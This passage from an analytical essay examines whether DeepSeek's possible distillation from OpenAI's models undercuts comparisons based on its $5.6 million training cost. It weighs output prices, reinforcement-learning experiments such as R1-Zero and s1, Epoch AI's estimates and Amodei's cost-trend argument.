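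## How far distillation would undercut the cost comparison

People have used the $5.6 million figure to support three claims. The first is that the computing for V3's final training run cost about that much. The second is that a company with no other model to learn from could have matched V3 for about the same money. The third is that building a model better than any existing one now costs about that much.

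DeepSeek made only the run-cost claim. The other two claims came from the reaction to R1. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, an essay from February 2025, describes the popular story that a small Chinese company had matched billion-dollar American models "for mere millions", and that powerful AI might therefore be far cheaper to develop than people had believed.

Distillation cannot affect the run-cost claim, because V3's training took 2.788 million GPU hours regardless of who or what wrote the training text. Buying outputs from OpenAI would have been an extra expense, but DeepSeek's cost figure covers only chip time. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for that reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That criticism applies whether or not DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs. The no-teacher and frontier claims are more vulnerable to evidence of distillation,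 because they concern what someone else would have to spend.

### The undercutting argument

The case against the cost comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. DeepSeek trained its models on OpenAI's outputs.
2. Those outputs supplied abilities that DeepSeek would otherwise have had to pay to develop.
3. The saving was large.
4. Comparing DeepSeek's costs with American companies' spending is therefore misleading.

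The public evidence makes it plausible that DeepSeek used some of OpenAI's outputs, but it does not establish large-scale use. Even if DeepSeek did use them, showing that this undercuts the cost comparison would take separate evidence that it needed the outputs and could not have replaced them cheaply.

### What the outputs would have cost

Prices from the time show roughly how much text DeepSeek could have bought. This table lists hypothetical purchases at o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens and an assumed $10 per million for GPT-4o. It excludes the much smaller cost of the prompts.

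| Hypothetical purchase | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's 1.5 million fine-tuning examples, from GPT-4o | 2.1 billion | $10 | $21,000 |
| R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples, from o1 | 4 billion | $60 | $240,000 |
| 1 per cent of V3's pretraining text, from GPT-4o | 148 billion | $10 | $1.48 million |
| All of V3's pretraining text, from GPT-4o | 14.8 trillion | $10 | $148 million |

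The R1 row assumes 5,000 tokens per example. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives the true average as 5,355, which would raise the cost to about $259,000. The V3 fine-tuning row assumes about 1,420 tokens per example, the same length as the general examples in R1's set.

Text bought from OpenAI cannot plausibly have made up most of V3's pretraining data. Buying half of the data would have cost $74 million, about 13 times the reported cost of the run, and DeepSeek would have had to collect trillions of tokens without OpenAI stopping it. Buying one per cent would have been affordable, but DeepSeek denies having added any model-generated text during pretraining.

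Post-training data would have been cheap by comparison. Two months after R1's release, *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) reported the API launch of o1-pro, a more powerful version of o1 for which OpenAI charged $600 per million tokens. Even at that price, R1's examples would have cost only $2.4 million. But OpenAI charged customers for o1's hidden reasoning without showing it to them, so much of the $240,000 would have paid for text that DeepSeek never received.

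A small purchase can still save far more than its price. An API customer pays for the computing behind each answer and at most a small fraction of what it cost to develop the model. If human experts charged $50 per worked solution, 800,000 solutions would cost $40 million. Good examples also save the buyer some of the experiments needed to learn what good examples look like.

However, distillation could have saved DeepSeek no more than the cost of its cheapest alternative, and it had a cheaper one than human experts. DeepSeek reported spending only $10,000 of computing time on creating R1's fine-tuning data, because a partly trained R1 wrote most of it. The third premise therefore depends heavily on whether DeepSeek could have brought R1 to that point without training on another model's outputs.

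### Whether DeepSeek needed a teacher

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek could have developed strong reasoning without OpenAI's outputs. Training without example solutions raised its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, close to o1's 79.2. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the score reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem.

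R1-Zero was a poor assistant, though. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests open-ended answers, it scored 24.7, compared with 70.0 for V3 and 87.6 for R1. It was also much worse than V3 at following formatting instructions. Ordinary ChatGPT answers would be most useful for teaching these skills, so R1-Zero's success in mathematics does not show that DeepSeek could have developed those skills cheaply on its own.

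Another complication is that R1-Zero's base model was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the o1 preview. If that is right, those pages could have included worked solutions from older OpenAI models but nothing from o1.

DeepSeek also ran a control on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before any o1 output existed. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's own post-trained version. On the 2025 competition, whose problems were written after the base model's release, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6. Copying from o1 cannot explain these gains. But the control does not rule out that the base model benefited from text generated by older models, and its score of 22.3 per cent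 is far below R1-Zero's.

The size and quality of the base model seem to matter a lot. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and it saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. This suggests that R1's reasoning depended on expensive pretraining, most of which the $5.576 million covers.

Other developers have since had similar results. In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported 50 per cent on AIME 2024 after applying reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, slightly better than DeepSeek achieved with the same model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes a much larger reasoning model that scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025 and was trained without distillation from other companies' models. *Distillation Aint What It Used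 To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, questions whether Microsoft could have removed every reasoning trace from its data, since such traces are now all over the internet. Microsoft's result also came after DeepSeek had published its method, so it cannot show what the first attempt would have cost.

Two experiments on models with 32 billion parameters show how much training on a stronger model's outputs can help. In the first, DeepSeek gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared it with a version fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples. The distilled version scored higher on every test, including 72.6 per cent against 47.0 on AIME 2024 and 57.2 against 40.2 on a programming test. DeepSeek concluded that smaller models trained by reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones.

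In the second experiment, *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less data. They fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU hours. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and to 56.7 when the researchers made it continue reasoning whenever it would otherwise have stopped. Gemini scored 60.0.

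| Starting model | Further training | Teacher | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's base model, 671 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | None | 77.9% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | None | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | None | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples (s1) | Gemini | 56.7% |

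The strong s1 result from a small purchase depended on careful selection of the 1,000 training examples. Muennighoff and colleagues collected traces for about 59,000 questions and chose the best by quality, difficulty and variety. Models trained on 1,000 examples chosen in simpler ways scored around 30 points lower on average. Only 53.6 per cent of the solutions in the s1 set were correct, so the model probably learned more about how to work through problems than about mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model.

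That conclusion supports both sides. Even a small purchase of OpenAI's outputs could have spared DeepSeek much trial and error, but the traces work only because a model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, and DeepSeek paid for V3's pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter comparison is also an imperfect guide to R1, because the student model in it learned from a far larger one, while V3's base model was big enough to reach 77.9 per cent on its own.

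The second premise is therefore weak for mathematical reasoning and stronger for general assistance, where no experiment like R1-Zero exists.

### How large the saving could have been

Distillation could also have saved pretraining costs, if V3 would have needed more pretraining to do as well without it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the apparent saving in computing was several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat comparable models while using a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper bound on the effect of distillation, because the developers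 made other improvements too.

If a teacher model had cut V3's computing needs by a factor of three, a company without one would have had to spend about $17 million to match V3. If the factor were six, it would have had to spend about $33 million. Either figure would refute the no-teacher claim as usually stated, but both are a small fraction of a billion dollars. Both are probably too high for V3, because they assume that DeepSeek relied on distillation as heavily as the developers in Epoch AI's examples did.

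In April 2026 the White House adopted a version of the undercutting argument. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation, mainly by Chinese companies. He wrote that the resulting models do not fully replicate the originals but perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. An Associated Press story in Newsday linked the memo to DeepSeek's low-cost model from the previous year. The memo's wording fits Epoch AI's finding that savings look largest on particular tests. But a low-cost distilled model that falls short of the original is not evidence that frontier models have become cheap to develop.

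Several analysts think distillation contributes less than such statements imply. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have a "negligible" effect on its next model. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve post-training meaningfully, but he did not consider distillation crucial to Chinese models' abilities. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would only temporarily set back the companies that rely on it.

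Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which a teacher model cannot supply. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distilled examples mostly give this process a better starting point, and that the hard part is building varied problems and reliable ways of checking answers.

These judgements concern the models of 2026 and may understate what distillation could have done for V3. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mattered more before developers expanded reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning then accounted for more of the improvement over the base model. V3 dates from the end of that period.

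### Who should bear the cost of the teacher

If DeepSeek did learn from OpenAI's models, it is not obvious how much of their development cost to add to DeepSeek's. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), which tested models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, found that distillation can beat ordinary training on a limited computing budget if the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer must build the teacher just to train one student, ordinary training is better. The students in the study learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so the exact savings don't carry over to text bought through an API, but both cases raise the question of how much of the teacher's cost to count.

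Take a teacher that cost $100 million to develop, a number chosen only for illustration:

- **As a sunk cost**, it adds nothing. OpenAI had already spent the money and would have done so without DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total stays at $5.6 million, plus whatever it paid for outputs.
- **As a shared cost**, it adds a portion based on use. If DeepSeek accounted for a thousandth of the teacher's use, its share would be $100,000.
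- **As a cost of being first**, it counts in full, and the total becomes about $105.6 million.

Treating the cost of OpenAI's models as sunk makes sense for estimating what a follower must spend today. Counting their full cost makes sense for the frontier claim, because a company at the frontier has no better model to learn from. Neither method fits the no-teacher claim. A company without access to OpenAI's outputs would not have to rebuild OpenAI's models, but it would pay for the cheapest substitute, whether that was human annotators, more pretraining or its own reinforcement learning.

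V3 was also trained on outputs from an internal version of R1, and the $5.576 million almost certainly excludes that model's cost. The figure covers only 5,000 GPU hours of post-training, while R1-Zero alone later took 101,000. If the internal model cost roughly as much as the full $294,000 reported for R1, including it would raise the V3 figure by about 5 per cent. The research that led to the internal model probably cost much more, but DeepSeek has not published an amount.

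A company that follows another also saves money without copying any outputs. Once OpenAI had shown that o1 worked and said that it used large-scale reinforcement learning, other companies knew the approach was worth pursuing. Epoch AI notes that several produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computation. It estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though it calls the o1 number speculative. If distillation rarely cuts computation tenfold, it probably cannot explain the whole gap.

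### What else explains the gap

Falling costs and a mismatched comparison may explain most of the cost gap without any distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He took no position on the distillation reports and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training for the sake of argument.

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by about a factor of four each year. He also judged V3 worse than the leading American models by the equivalent of a factor of two in cost. He multiplied the two factors and concluded that a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as its American predecessors, which made DeepSeek "on-trend at best". Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about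 $45 million, which is consistent with his figure for Sonnet.

Both factors were rough estimates by the head of a competing company, in an essay defending export controls on chips to China. Distillation may also explain part of the general trend, since developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones. But Amodei said that Sonnet's training had not involved any larger or more expensive model. If so, Anthropic had built a stronger model than V3 without a teacher for tens of millions of dollars, and on Amodei's trend the same result would have cost perhaps $10 million by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Lambert, however, attributes much of Sonnet's strength in that period to distillation from Anthropic's larger Opus models, which contradicts Amodei's statement.

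The comparison with "billions" has a simpler flaw, which is that it sets the cost of one training run against the entire budgets of American companies, including research, failed experiments and chips. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. If those reports were right, DeepSeek's total spending was much closer to that of its American rivals than the headlines suggested.

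DeepSeek's defenders can also reply that every AI company builds on other people's work. American developers pay firms such as Scale and Mercor to have human experts write out solutions, which *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes as distilling from humans. Thinking Machines, an American company, also used outputs from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This reply makes DeepSeek look less unusual, but it doesn't support the no-teacher claim, because if every company learns from others, no company's costs show what it would take to work alone.

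The frontier claim fails even if DeepSeek used none of OpenAI's outputs. Amodei estimated that V3 came close to the performance of American models that were 7 to 10 months older, so its cost is what DeepSeek spent to nearly match those older models. He also argued that companies respond to greater efficiency by training more capable models, so spending on the best ones would keep rising.
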